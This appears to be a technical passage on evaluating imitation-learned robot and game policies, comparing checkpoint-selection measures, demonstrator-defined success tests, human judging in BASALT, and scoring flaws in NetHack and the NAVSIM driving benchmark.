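In *SynthDemo-RL*, Kingetsu, Kurihara and colleagues (2026) found that demonstrations with similar grades can differ greatly in their value for training. They wrote a program that solved simulated table-top tasks using information hidden from the robot's cameras, and kept only its successful attempts. They trained the same starting policy on either 50 of these synthetic demonstrations per task or 50 human ones, for the same number of training steps. Robometer gave the two kinds of demonstration similar final progress scores, but policies trained on the synthetic ones succeeded 56.7% of the time, compared with 97.7% for those trained on the human ones.

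The similar scores were correct, because every synthetic demonstration had completed its task and a model that estimates completion should rate them highly. Robometer's progress estimates also reflected a difference in how the attempts unfolded, rising less steadily for the synthetic demonstrations in two of the three groups of tasks. The result doesn't show how well Robometer would have graded the trained policies, because the researchers counted the policies' successes with the simulator's own check.

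Final progress leaves out properties of a demonstration that matter to an imitator. In one group of tasks, the program's commands were at or near their limits in 15.8% of frames, compared with 2.7% for people, and its movements were nearly twice as jerky. The success rate in that group was 55.3% with the program's demonstrations and 97.8% with human ones. When the researchers made the program move more gently, its rate rose only to 60.2%, so those differences explain only part of the gap. An evaluator who wants to know whether an imitator moves as the demonstrator did, or whether its recordings would make good training data, needs a separate measure.

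## Choosing among policies by their closeness to the demonstrations

Training usually produces many policies, because engineers try different algorithms, network sizes and learning rates, and save copies of each policy, called checkpoints, during training. An evaluator who doesn't trust the environment return, and has no learned reward model that passes the tests described earlier, can choose the policy closest to the demonstrations. The choice depends on how the evaluator measures closeness.

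### Four measures on nine tasks

Hussenot and colleagues compared such measures on nine simulated tasks. In five, a robot walks or runs, and in the other four, the Adroit hand opens a door, hammers a nail, turns a pen or moves an object to a target. They trained policies with behavioural cloning, adversarial imitation and Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning (PWIL), which rewards a policy for staying near the recorded states and actions. For each algorithm and task, they trained 500 agents, using 100 combinations of settings with five random seeds each, for a total of more than 10,000 agents.

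They then simulated practitioners choosing among these policies. Each practitioner received 25 of the 100 combinations at random and kept the fully trained policy that scored best on one measure. The researchers recorded that policy's environment return and repeated this 100 times for each measure.

Action error is the average squared difference between the action a policy would take in each recorded state and the action the demonstrator took there. Computing it doesn't require running the policy in the environment.

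State divergence compares the states a policy visits with the states in the recordings. Hussenot and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance, which is the least total movement needed to turn one collection of states into the other:

$$W=\min_{T}\sum_{i,j}T_{ij}\,\lVert x_i-y_j\rVert$$

Here $x_i$ is a state the imitator visited, $y_j$ is a recorded state, and $T_{ij}$ is the share of steps moved from $x_i$ to $y_j$. In the toy door example, the positions are 0 for shut, 1 for ajar and 2 for wide open. Under the policy that pushes twice, the door is wide open for three fifths of the steps, where the demonstrator had it ajar, so the policy's distance is 0.6. A policy that never pushes has a distance of 0.8. The researchers rescaled every coordinate of the state to a standard deviation of 1 before measuring distances.

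Random network distillation measures how familiar a state is. One neural network, $f$, has random weights that never change, so it turns each state into arbitrary numbers. A second network, $\hat f$, learns to reproduce those numbers for the recorded states, and its predictions tend to be worse on states unlike those. A state's score is $e^{-\lVert f(s)-\hat f(s)\rVert}$, which is close to 1 for familiar states, and a policy's score is the average of its state scores over an episode.

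The remaining measure is imitation return, the total of the reward that adversarial imitation or PWIL computes for its own use.

### State divergence did best

Selecting by state divergence gave the best policies for all three algorithms, with returns similar to the demonstrator's in both groups of tasks. State divergence was also the best measure for ranking policies by return in a separate test. Action error did worse, but selecting by it still gave policies with at least 75% of the demonstrator's return for some pairings of algorithm and task. Random network distillation worked well for walking and running but poorly for the Adroit hand, possibly because the starting positions there vary more.

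Imitation return was usually a worse measure for choosing policies than action error. A discriminator's scores shift as the imitator changes, and their scale depends on the settings, including which of three reward formulas an adversarial run used. If three policies, each scored by a different formula, copy the demonstrator perfectly for 200 steps, $D$ is 0.5 throughout and their totals are 139 under $-\ln(1-D)$, 0 under the log-odds, and −139 under $\ln D$. In the earlier door example, a policy that never opened the door averaged 0.49 per step under $-\ln(1-D)$, or about 98 in total, so an evaluator comparing raw totals would choose it over two of the three perfect copies.

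Action error favours cloning when the practitioner is also choosing the algorithm. Cloning trains a policy to minimise this error, so the policies with the lowest error came from cloning even where they clearly weren't the best. Practitioners who chose by state divergence did about as well as if they had known the best algorithm.

Computing the measures on held-out demonstrations instead of training demonstrations made little difference, so the researchers suggest using all the demonstrations for training. Being able to pick earlier checkpoints by state divergence almost always helped on tasks that the policies hadn't already nearly solved.

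Hussenot and colleagues also tried borrowing settings that had worked on other tasks whose reward was known. This did worse than choosing by state divergence, even with access to every other task in the group. Borrowing is even riskier for human demonstrations, because Orsini and colleagues found that the best settings differ between human and machine-made data.

Choosing by environment return produced much higher returns on the Adroit tasks than any of the substitutes did. Published results that rely on it therefore overstate what an engineer without a reward would achieve. Some of the chosen policies outscored the demonstrator, which the researchers call an artefact of the selection, because all three algorithms are designed only to copy the demonstrator. The practice continues. *A Comparison of Imitation Learning Algorithms for Bimanual Manipulation* (2024) chose its settings by the highest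 average environment reward. *WireCraft* (2026), a benchmark for robots that handle wires, picked checkpoints using the same attempts it reports, but warns that the figures are optimistic.

### What the study can't show about human demonstrators

The demonstrators were programs trained for environment return, which was also the study's gold standard. A policy that closely matches a demonstrator has a similar return under any reward, so a measure that finds close copies will also find policies with returns near the demonstrator's. The study shows that state divergence finds close copies, but it didn't test demonstrators whose goal differed from the environment's reward.

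Repeating the study with the human door recordings would unfairly make state divergence look bad, because the study's gold standard is return. A near-perfect copy of the people would get a return of roughly 800, while a policy chosen by return could get more than 3,000, so the faithful copy would count as a poor choice.

The stop option causes a more serious problem because it can make state divergence itself rank policies wrongly. In the same example, the person left the door at 1.3 radians after 110 steps, but imitators A, B and C had to act for 200 steps. The table gives the Wasserstein distance in radians, using only the hinge angle. It assumes that the door stands at 0.6 radians for the few steps between 0.2 and 1.0 radians, then moves steadily, and that B holds it at 1.36 radians.

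| Policy | Average angle | Distance from the recording | Recording padded to 200 steps | Imitator cut at step 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, holds the door at 1.3 | 0.79 | 0.42 | 0 | 0 |
| B, keeps pushing | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0 |
| C, too slow to finish | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Never opens the door | 0 | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.37 |

The person's average angle was 0.37 radians. Without padding or cutting, C has the smallest distance by far, and a policy that never opens the door scores better than A. A scores badly because it stays so long at the angle where the person stopped, and B scores slightly worse because it also goes further. An evaluator who followed the advice to choose by state divergence would keep a policy that fails.

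With the recording padded, the Wasserstein distance ranks the policies in the order this person would probably give: A, B, C, then the policy that does nothing. The discriminator in the earlier comparison ranked B below C after padding because it treated anything past 1.35 radians as a separate category, whereas the Wasserstein distance reflects how close 1.36 is to 1.3. Cutting still can't separate A from B.

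Action error can't distinguish A from B either, because the recording ends before they diverge. Random network distillation would probably give A a high score, because the recording includes a door at 1.3 radians. But the recording also includes a shut door, so a policy that reaches for the handle and never opens the door would score high too.

In practice, an evaluator would compute these distances on all 39 numbers in the door task's observation, so the hinge angle could have little effect on the result. Two states that differ by one standard deviation in every coordinate are 6.24 apart, and making their hinge angles equal reduces the distance only to 6.16. An evaluator who cares about the door should compute the distance on its angle separately.

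### Dividing by the demonstrator's score

Another weakness of straight-line distances is that two states can be close together with a barrier between them, as Chiang, Lan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Expert Proximity as Surrogate Rewards for Single Demonstration Imitation Learning*. For example, a nearly undone latch is numerically close to an undone one, but the door can't open until the latch is fully undone.

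Their method trains a network to judge whether one state can follow another in a single step. It then rewards the imitator for reaching states from which it could step back onto the demonstrator's path. As the network becomes more accurate, it accepts fewer states, so the imitator's total can fall while its behaviour improves. On three of five walking and running tasks, the total rose and then fell in this way. The researchers therefore divide the imitator's total by the total that the same network gives the demonstrator:

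$$\text{relative score}=\frac{\text{imitator's learned reward}}{\text{demonstrator's learned reward}}$$

An error that inflates both totals by the same factor cancels out. Checkpoints chosen by this ratio had returns 2% to 4% below the best checkpoint's on the five tasks. The gap was 13% to 45% for PWIL policies chosen by Wasserstein distance and 18% to 75% for cloned policies chosen by training loss. But the researchers applied each rule only to its own algorithm's checkpoints, so part of the difference may come from how much those checkpoints varied. The demonstrator was again a program trained on the environment reward.

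Human recordings differ in length from the imitator's runs, so the evaluator should again compute the ratio from averages per step instead of totals. The reward must also be positive. With $\ln D$, the ratio's numerator and denominator are both negative, so a worse imitator gets a larger ratio. The ratio also doesn't help to score what the imitator does after the person would have stopped.

A score can stop being informative even when its scale stays fixed. *A Change of Frame Makes the Capture Point Proprioceptive* (2026) describes a humanoid robot that learned to balance on one leg by following reference motions. The training reward levelled off once the robot could follow the motions, and it was essentially uncorrelated with success in a separate simulator. Success varied widely between neighbouring checkpoints, so the researchers tested every checkpoint and kept the one that balanced best.

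### Validation loss on robot data

Measuring state divergence requires running every candidate policy. On a real robot, that takes so much time that a person might as well watch and count successes. Engineers therefore often rely on validation loss, which is the training loss computed on held-out demonstrations. For simple forms of cloning, this loss is a kind of action error.

Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) tested this with human demonstrators in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*. In simulation, they measured each checkpoint's success rate over 50 attempts. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, or the last one, gave a success rate 10% to 100% below the best. Luck accounts for some of that gap, but it can't account for the largest differences. If 40 checkpoints all had a true success rate of 70%, the highest measured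 rate would be about 84%, and a typical checkpoint would look 17% worse than the best.

One cause is that a task may have several right answers. *CLIPort* (2021), a paper on training a robot to follow written instructions, gives the example of putting yellow blocks in a bowl. Validation loss is high if the robot picks up a different yellow block than the demonstrator did, even though any of them would do.

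Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, trained four kinds of policy on 12 to 200 human demonstrations of a robot arm putting a ball in a basket, then compared their action error on held-out demonstrations with their success in 930 real attempts. Within each kind, policies with lower error succeeded more often, but the number of training demonstrations predicted success just as well. Across kinds, the ranking by error was nearly the reverse of the ranking by success, and the policies with the lowest error succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts. The reversal arose partly because the study measured error over different numbers of future steps for different policies.

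In 96% of attempts by those lowest-error policies, the arm never moved. The recordings began with the person holding still, and a policy that stays still agrees with those moments perfectly. Held-out recordings can't reveal the failure, because the person always moved in the end. When Cowling cut the idle openings from the training data, successes rose from 2 in 40 attempts to 34 in 70. For another kind of policy, action error predicted success well once the analysis included only attempts in which the arm had moved, with a rank correlation of −0.81. (A value of −1 would mean that lower error always went with higher success.)

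Validation loss can also rise while a policy improves. Many current robot policies learn by restoring recorded actions that the training program has corrupted with noise. Their loss measures how well they restore actions at every noise level, not the quality of the action they finally take. Kripner and Straka (2026), in *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, trained such a policy to move a chess king, using demonstrations from a program that imitated human variability. With 100 demonstrations, validation loss was lowest after about 2,000 updates, when the success rate was zero. The loss then more than doubled while success rose to 10%. Action error fell steadily but was little help in judging the policies. After 79,000 updates, it was 22 to 24 millimetres for every amount of training data, while success rates ranged from 8% to 48%.

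### Giving some errors more weight

Two measures from 2026 are meant to count only the errors that matter. One of them, *Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), uses a vision-language model to mark the decisive moments in each recording, such as a grasp. It ignores action error elsewhere and allows for small differences in timing. Over 27 policies in simulation, its rank correlation with success was −0.87, compared with −0.61 for action error over whole recordings. When only the amount of training data varied, whole-recording error ranked the policies almost backwards, with a correlation of +0.90, while the new measure's correlation was −0.70.

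For the door task, the model would probably mark the grip and the latch. It might leave out the last few degrees of the swing, where the person's objective and the environment reward differ. An evaluator would have to include them deliberately.

Kim, Nah and Lee (2026), in *RACE*, estimate which errors are harmless. For each recorded moment, they look up similar moments in successful recordings and measure how much the actions differed. A policy loses nothing for an error within that range, and larger errors reduce its score for the moment, $p_t$, below 1. The score for a recording of $T$ steps is

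$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_1p_2\cdots p_t$$

A large error therefore reduces the weight of everything after it, because the policy might never have reached those later states. On eight simulated tasks, this measure's average rank correlation with success was 0.83, compared with 0.52 for validation loss and −0.22 for action error. The researchers reversed the sign for errors, so higher is better. The validation loss estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.93.

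The running product penalizes late mistakes less than early ones. In a 100-step recording where one step scores 0.2 and the rest score 1, the total is 0.36 if the mistake comes at step 21 and 0.84 if it comes at step 81. The door's final angle depends on the last steps, so an evaluator who cares about it needs to check those steps separately.

### Which measure for which decision

Held-out action error is most useful within a single training run. Cowling recommends it for deciding when to stop training and for spotting broken runs, but not for choosing between kinds of policy or between runs that differ only in their random seed. Held-out loss can also help choose training data. *DataMIL* (Dass, Khaddaj and colleagues, 2025) selected recordings by their estimated effect on this loss, and the resulting policies did only slightly worse than those trained on recordings selected by measured success.

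State divergence is the best-supported measure for comparing algorithms and settings in a simulator, as long as the demonstrations and the imitator's episodes have the same length. If human recordings vary in length, an evaluator can compute the divergence twice, once with the episodes padded to equal length and once with them cut. If the same policy comes first both times, the choice doesn't depend on what the person wanted after stopping. If different policies come first, the evaluator has to find that out.

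The relative score works better for comparing checkpoints from one adversarial run. Random network distillation works best as a warning, since a low score can show that a policy has gone outside what was demonstrated. A high score is little evidence that the policy finished the task.

The measures from Huang and colleagues and from Kim and colleagues can narrow a long list of checkpoints to a few worth running on a real robot. The shortlist should include several checkpoints, because in Kim and colleagues' simulations with held-out demonstrations, the top-ranked of 12 checkpoints was the best in only 44% of cases, but the top five included the best in 95%.

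## Measuring success as the demonstrator meant it

Finding out what the demonstrator wanted is the hard part, but an evaluator who knows can test for it directly. For the Adroit door, the test can be as simple as checking whether the hinge reached the angle that satisfied the demonstrator. This test doesn't need the environment's reward, and the imitator can pass it without moving as the demonstrator did.

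### Recording the goal and the reason for stopping

The easiest time to find out what demonstrators are trying to do is during the recording session. BASALT, a series of competitions in the video game Minecraft, did this well. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *BEDD*, published nearly 14,000 videos of people doing four tasks, together with the exact instructions. The instructions for one task were to look for a cave, quit the game once inside one, and not dig down from the surface, with a limit of three minutes. An evaluator therefore knows the goal, a forbidden shortcut and when players should stop.

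The dataset also shows whether each player quit, ran out of time or died. The researchers count an episode as successful if the player quit, which gives a success rate of 95%. This rule is sometimes wrong. In 67 cave episodes, the player found a cave but kept looking for more. These episodes count as failures and make up about one in six failures on that task. Another episode counts as a success even though the player quit within two seconds, probably by accident.

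Asking demonstrators why they stopped avoids this guesswork. After each door recording, they could choose between "satisfied", "gave up" and "something went wrong". Asking whether they would have minded the door being further open also helps to distinguish demonstrators who stopped to save time from those who wanted to keep a corridor clear.

BASALT also lets the imitator end its own episode, as the demonstrator could. Agents found this hard to learn. In *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the second-placed team reports that its agent tended to quit too early, so the team let it quit only when its probability of quitting passed a threshold. The winning team wrote the ending of the cave task by hand, making its agent stop when an image classifier was confident that the agent was in a cave.

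### Writing the success test

The threshold should come from the demonstrator, with some slack. The person in the running example left the door at 1.3 radians, but people don't place doors to the nearest hundredth of a radian. If the person's satisfactory attempts ended between 1.25 and 1.4 radians, a threshold of 1.25 accepts everything the person accepted. The evaluator should leave out abandoned attempts, because a single one could lower the threshold for every imitator.

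If the demonstrator didn't want the door open too wide, the success measure also needs an upper limit. With limits of 1.25 and 1.33 radians, imitator A succeeds because it holds the door at 1.3, while imitator B fails because it keeps pushing past 1.35.

The evaluator also has to decide when the door must be at the right angle. An imitator that flings the door open and lets it swing shut succeeds if one moment is enough, but fails if the door must still be open at the end or stay open for 20 steps in a row. One moment may be enough for someone who wanted to slip through, while someone carrying boxes needs the door to stay open. The evaluator can't get the answer from the simulator, because the Farama Foundation treats the task as continuing forever and never ends an episode on success.

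Some demonstrators also care how the imitator does the task. Poole and Lee (2026), in *Feedback Manipulation Regularization*, measure this with a separate cost. In one simulated task, people steer a ball to a goal along a chosen route, and the cost rises by 1 whenever a policy hits a hidden hazard off that route. In three others, the demonstrator is a program that deliberately hops, swims or walks slowly, and the cost rises by 1 for every time step above a speed limit. Poole and Lee argue that return doesn't reveal departures from the demonstrated behaviour when the unwanted behaviour earns about as much as the wanted one.

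An evaluator of the door task could count how often the hand slams the door into the stopper, but a cost like this covers only the faults that someone thought of in advance. In Poole and Lee's speed tasks, the cost used for evaluation also generated the training feedback, so a low cost partly shows that the policy learned to do well on that particular measure.

### The four door trajectories at different thresholds

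The table gives the first step at which the door reaches each angle. As before, B holds the door at 1.36 radians, and C moves at half the person's speed.

| Threshold in radians | Person | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 161 |
| 1.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 1.3 | 110 | 110 | 110 | never |
| Just past 1.35 | never | never | 116 | never |
| 1.4 | never | never | never | never |

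All three imitators succeed at a threshold of 1.0 radian. Only A and B succeed at 1.3, and only B does just beyond 1.35. All three fail at 1.4, the threshold in Rajeswaran and colleagues' success test. C earned a higher return than the person it copied, but it fails at that person's threshold.

Varying the threshold shows which conclusions depend on it. C does no better than A or B at any angle, so an evaluator can reject it without knowing exactly how far the person wanted the door open. The choice between A and B depends on the angle. The same check works for success rates. Suppose one policy gets the door past 1.0 radian in 95% of its attempts but past 1.35 in only 40%, while another passes those angles in 80% and 75% of its attempts. Their order reverses somewhere between the two angles, and the evaluator has to find out which side of that point the demonstrator's threshold is on.

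Trying several thresholds also reduces the main weakness of a yes-or-no test, which gives a door opened to 1.29 radians the same score as one that never moved. But an evaluator should choose the main threshold before seeing the results, because afterwards it is easy to pick the one that favours a preferred method.

### Keeping speed apart from success

Time to first success belongs in a separate column because demonstrators differ in how much they care about it. Averaging it over only the successful attempts can mislead. Suppose policy P opens easy doors in 50 steps and never opens hard ones, while policy Q opens easy doors in 50 steps and hard ones in 150. If half the doors are hard, P averages 50 steps and Q averages 100, even though Q is just as fast on the easy doors and also opens the hard ones.

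Reporting the share of attempts that have succeeded by certain steps avoids this problem:

| Policy | By step 50 | By step 100 | By step 150 | By step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Q | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

Behavior after the first success needs its own figures, such as the final angle and the share of the remaining steps in which the door stays within the person's limits. Return combines all of this and gives imitator A credit for the steps after the person would have stopped. Separating the figures removes that credit but leaves the evaluator without a single number for ranking policies. If one policy is faster and another holds the door more steadily, the evaluator needs to know the demonstrator's preferences to rank them.

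### How many attempts are enough

Suppose an imitator succeeds in 45 of 50 episodes. Its measured success rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 96%. This comes from Wilson's formula, which works better than the usual "plus or minus" when rates are close to 0 or 1:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

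Here $\hat p$ is the measured rate, $n$ is the number of episodes and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

A second imitator with 40 successes in 50 has an interval of about 67% to 89%, so the ten-point gap between the two could easily be chance. An evaluation needs about 200 episodes per policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between success rates of 90% and 80%.

Testing every policy on the same door positions makes better use of the episodes. The simulator places the door at random within about 10 centimetres in each direction, but an evaluator can set the position by hand. If the weaker imitator opens only doors that the stronger one also opens, the two differ on five doors, all favouring the stronger one. When two equally good policies differ on five doors, all five favour the same policy one time in 16, so this result would be suggestive but still not conclusive.

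These intervals describe only one trained policy. It takes several training runs to find out how well the same algorithm would do if trained again.

### When people should judge instead

A success test needs something that a program can measure. BASALT's organisers chose tasks whose success is hard to measure that way, such as building a beautiful waterfall and taking a scenic picture of it, or building a house in the style of the surrounding village. They supplied no reward function. Judges read the task description, watched videos of two agents starting from the same place in the same world, and chose the better one or declared a draw. The form called the agents "left player" and "right player", so judges didn't know whose work they were watching.

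A rating system called TrueSkill turned these choices into scores. It keeps an estimate of each agent's skill and of how uncertain that estimate is, and a win against a strong opponent raises the estimate more than a win against a weak one. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, report these scores from the 2022 competition, where 0 is the average of everyone compared:

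| Player | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert 2 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| Human expert 1 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| GoUp, the winning team | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| Behavioural cloning | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| Random actions | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

The judges also answered more specific questions, which revealed differences that a yes-or-no test would have missed. GoUp's agent created waterfalls about as often as the human experts did, but it chose worse places for them and took worse pictures.

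Judging the result is different from judging the imitation. GoUp's agent built its houses with a fixed script, which did not count against it if the house looked good. BASALT therefore included a separate question about which player seemed more human. An evaluator should also judge the two separately, because an agent can achieve the demonstrator's objective without copying the demonstrator's habits.

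#### What human comparisons cost

The 2022 evaluation collected 3,049 usable comparisons from 65 people. It cost $14,849, or about $4.87 per comparison, and each comparison took around five minutes. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021) had planned on about $100 per submission, which would buy only 20 comparisons at the later price. If judges prefer one policy in 14 out of 20, the 95% interval for the true preference rate runs from about 48% to 85%, so the two policies may be equally good.

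Even thousands of comparisons may not be enough to rank similar agents reliably. The top three teams in 2021 had average scores of 0.67, 0.61 and 0.55, and Shah and colleagues think a repeat of the evaluation could have ranked them differently. They also note that the scores are meaningful only within the group of agents compared. An agent's score can therefore rise from one year to the next because its rivals got worse.

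#### How judges go wrong

Some judges answer carelessly. The 2022 organisers threw out 417 answers, 12% of the total, even though they had admitted only experienced workers who passed a Minecraft quiz. They found that it helped most to require judges to explain each choice in writing, because duplicated or irrelevant explanations revealed careless answers.

Judges also differ in how readily they call a draw. The share of comparisons judged a draw fell from 80% in 2021 to between 28% and 44% in 2022, depending on the task. The agents had improved, but the organisers had also replaced a small group of contractors with online workers, so part of the drop may have come from the change of judges.

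A low draw rate doesn't show that judges agree with one another. To measure agreement, an evaluator can show some pairs to two judges and calculate Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often the two judges agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. If they agree on 80% of pairs and each picks the left video half the time, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.6. Low agreement can mean that the policies are equally good. It can also mean that the instructions leave too much to the judges' own preferences, in which case the demonstrator is the best judge.

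An agent that does nothing can score well on some questions. Milani and colleagues suggest checking the random agent's scores, which should be poor on everything except avoiding harm. For the door task, an evaluator could include one video in which the hand never touches the handle and one of the person's own attempts. If judges don't rank the first near the bottom and the second near the top, the form or the videos need fixing before anyone compares imitators.

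Video length can also reveal which attempt is the person's, since people stopped when they were done and imitators ran for 200 steps. Cutting both videos shortly after the first success removes this cue but also hides whether the door stays open. As with automatic graders, it makes sense to take the door's angle from the simulator and ask people only about qualities like smoothness or care.

Replacing the judges with automatic labels can bring back the original problem. One 2021 team trained a reward model on labelled pairs of clips. Instead of asking judges which clip in each pair was better, the team used a rule that assumed human clips were always better than the agent's and later clips were always better than earlier ones. The model predicted these labels with over 80% accuracy, but training the agent on it didn't visibly improve the agent.

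### NetHack: playing to win and playing for points

NetHack is a 1987 dungeon game in which the player must fetch an amulet from the depths and escape with it. According to *diff History for Neural Language Agents* (2023), only about 0.96% of the games on a public server in January 2024 ended in a win. Research on NetHack usually measures progress by the game's points rather than by wins.

Hambro, Raileanu and colleagues (2022), in *Dungeons and Data*, collected games by people and by AutoAscend, a program with hand-written strategies that won a 2021 competition:

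| | People | AutoAscend |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 1,511,228 | 109,545 |
| Mean score | 127,218 | 10,105 |
| Median score | 836 | 5,422 |
| Median length in recorded steps | 1,724 | 28,181 |

People's mean score is more than 12 times AutoAscend's, but AutoAscend's median score is more than six times theirs, because a few people win and most die early. The human data include about 22,000 wins, or 1.5% of games. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) gives the average score of a winning game as 6.98 million. At that average, the wins account for about 80% of the human mean.

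Neither figure measures how well people achieved their own goals. The dataset's creators note that people may play for fun or discovery. Some wins came under self-imposed rules, such as wearing no armour, and some experts try to win with as few points as possible. The lowest possible winning score is 12,200, so an ordinary winner could score hundreds of times as many points as a perfect imitator of such an expert.

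A player can also score well without getting close to winning. AutoAscend's median score puts it in the top 7% of players. Winning requires descending around 50 levels, but *Katakomba* (2023) reports that AutoAscend gets no deeper than two levels in half its games.

The 2021 competition tried to correct for this by ranking entries by number of wins, then median score, then mean score, so that an agent that won would beat one that only collected points. But no entry came close to winning, so the median score decided the ranking. Some agents stayed on the top levels, where weak characters survive longer, and often starved there. Others ended their games once they had reached a certain score.

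Another fix is to imitate only players who won, because their final goal is much clearer. The dataset's software makes them easy to select, but this leaves out everyone who took the same risks and died. If a gamble kills three players out of four and saves the fourth, the winning games include only the fourth. An imitator trained on those games will learn that the gamble is safe, and an evaluator who compares the imitator with the same games won't notice the mistake. Using only successful door demonstrations carries a milder version of this risk.

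### Driving: rules that good drivers break

NAVSIM is a benchmark that uses recordings of real traffic to test programs that plan a car's path. The program proposes a path for the next four seconds, and the benchmark simulates and scores it. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, give the original formula:

$$\text{score}=\text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{EP}+5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

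NC falls below 1 if the car causes a collision, and DAC is 0 if it leaves the road. EP measures progress along the route, TTC measures whether the car keeps a safe time gap to a possible collision, and C measures comfort.

The human drivers' own paths don't get full marks. *TerraTransfer++* (2026) lists these results, on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Driver | No collisions | Stays on road | Time gap | Comfort | Progress | Total |
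|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 87.5 | 94.8 |
| DriveZero, trained without human demonstrations | 99.0 | 99.2 | 96.0 | 100 | 93.1 | 94.8 |
| PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner | 94.6 | 99.8 | 89.9 | 86.9 | 99.9 | 89.1 |

Almost all of the 5.2 points that people lose are for progress. The benchmark compares the distance they covered with the distance PDM-Closed would cover, so a person who slows down for a good reason loses points. DriveZero gets the same total as people by going further, but it causes more collisions and leaves the road more often, so most passengers would rate it below a human driver.

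The score also omits some aspects of driving. Zhu and colleagues built 42 pairs of paths that were nearly identical on every scored measure, but one path in each pair went the wrong way, for 8.8 metres on average. Scores within pairs differed by about 0.00002 on a scale of 0 to 1. They also compared seven planners before and after optimisation, mostly for this kind of score. The score rose for all seven, although one rise was small enough to be chance. Lane keeping got worse for six planners but improved for the seventh, NoRD, so optimisation doesn't always make it worse.

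NAVSIM's second version adds checks for driving direction, traffic lights, lane keeping and smoother motion. These catch wrong-way driving, but they also give human drivers more ways to fail. Song, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *DriveCritic* that the human paths in the benchmark's test set averaged only 0.90 on the extended score, using a formula that made no allowance for what the person did. About 13% of the paths failed the lane-keeping check, which a car fails if it stays more than half a metre from the middle of its lane for over two seconds. Drivers often do this to get past a stopped vehicle.

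The benchmark now excuses some of these penalties. As *CodeWAM* (2026) gives the rule, if the person's path gets 0 on an eligible check, every planner gets 1 on that check in that scene:

$$\tilde m=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } m^{\text{human}}=0\\ m & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

*DriveFuture* (2026) explains that this avoids false penalties from errors in the map labels and from manoeuvres that the situation required. It also reports that older published scores came from software without the corrected filter, so they aren't comparable with newer ones.

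The filter fixes the clearest cases, but it removes the check instead of testing whether the planner's deviation was justified in the same way as the person's. If the person moved left to pass a van, a planner that drifts right for no reason is excused too. If the person made a real mistake, the planner may repeat it without penalty. The filter also acts only when the person scores exactly 0, so it doesn't correct a progress score of 0.87 for a driver who slowed down near a crossing.

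Human comparison can cover some of those cases. Song and colleagues paired human paths with alternatives that made clearly more progress and were perfect on every other check, so the extended score always favoured the alternative. A judge preferred the human path in 304 of 503 such pairs, or 60%, and in 92% of another 663 pairs that traded lane keeping against progress. The researchers had picked scenes where they expected the score to do badly, so these figures don't give its overall error rate. The only judge was the paper's main author, who discarded pairs that were too ambiguous to judge. A second judge who didn't know the study's aim would make the preference for the slower human paths much more convincing.
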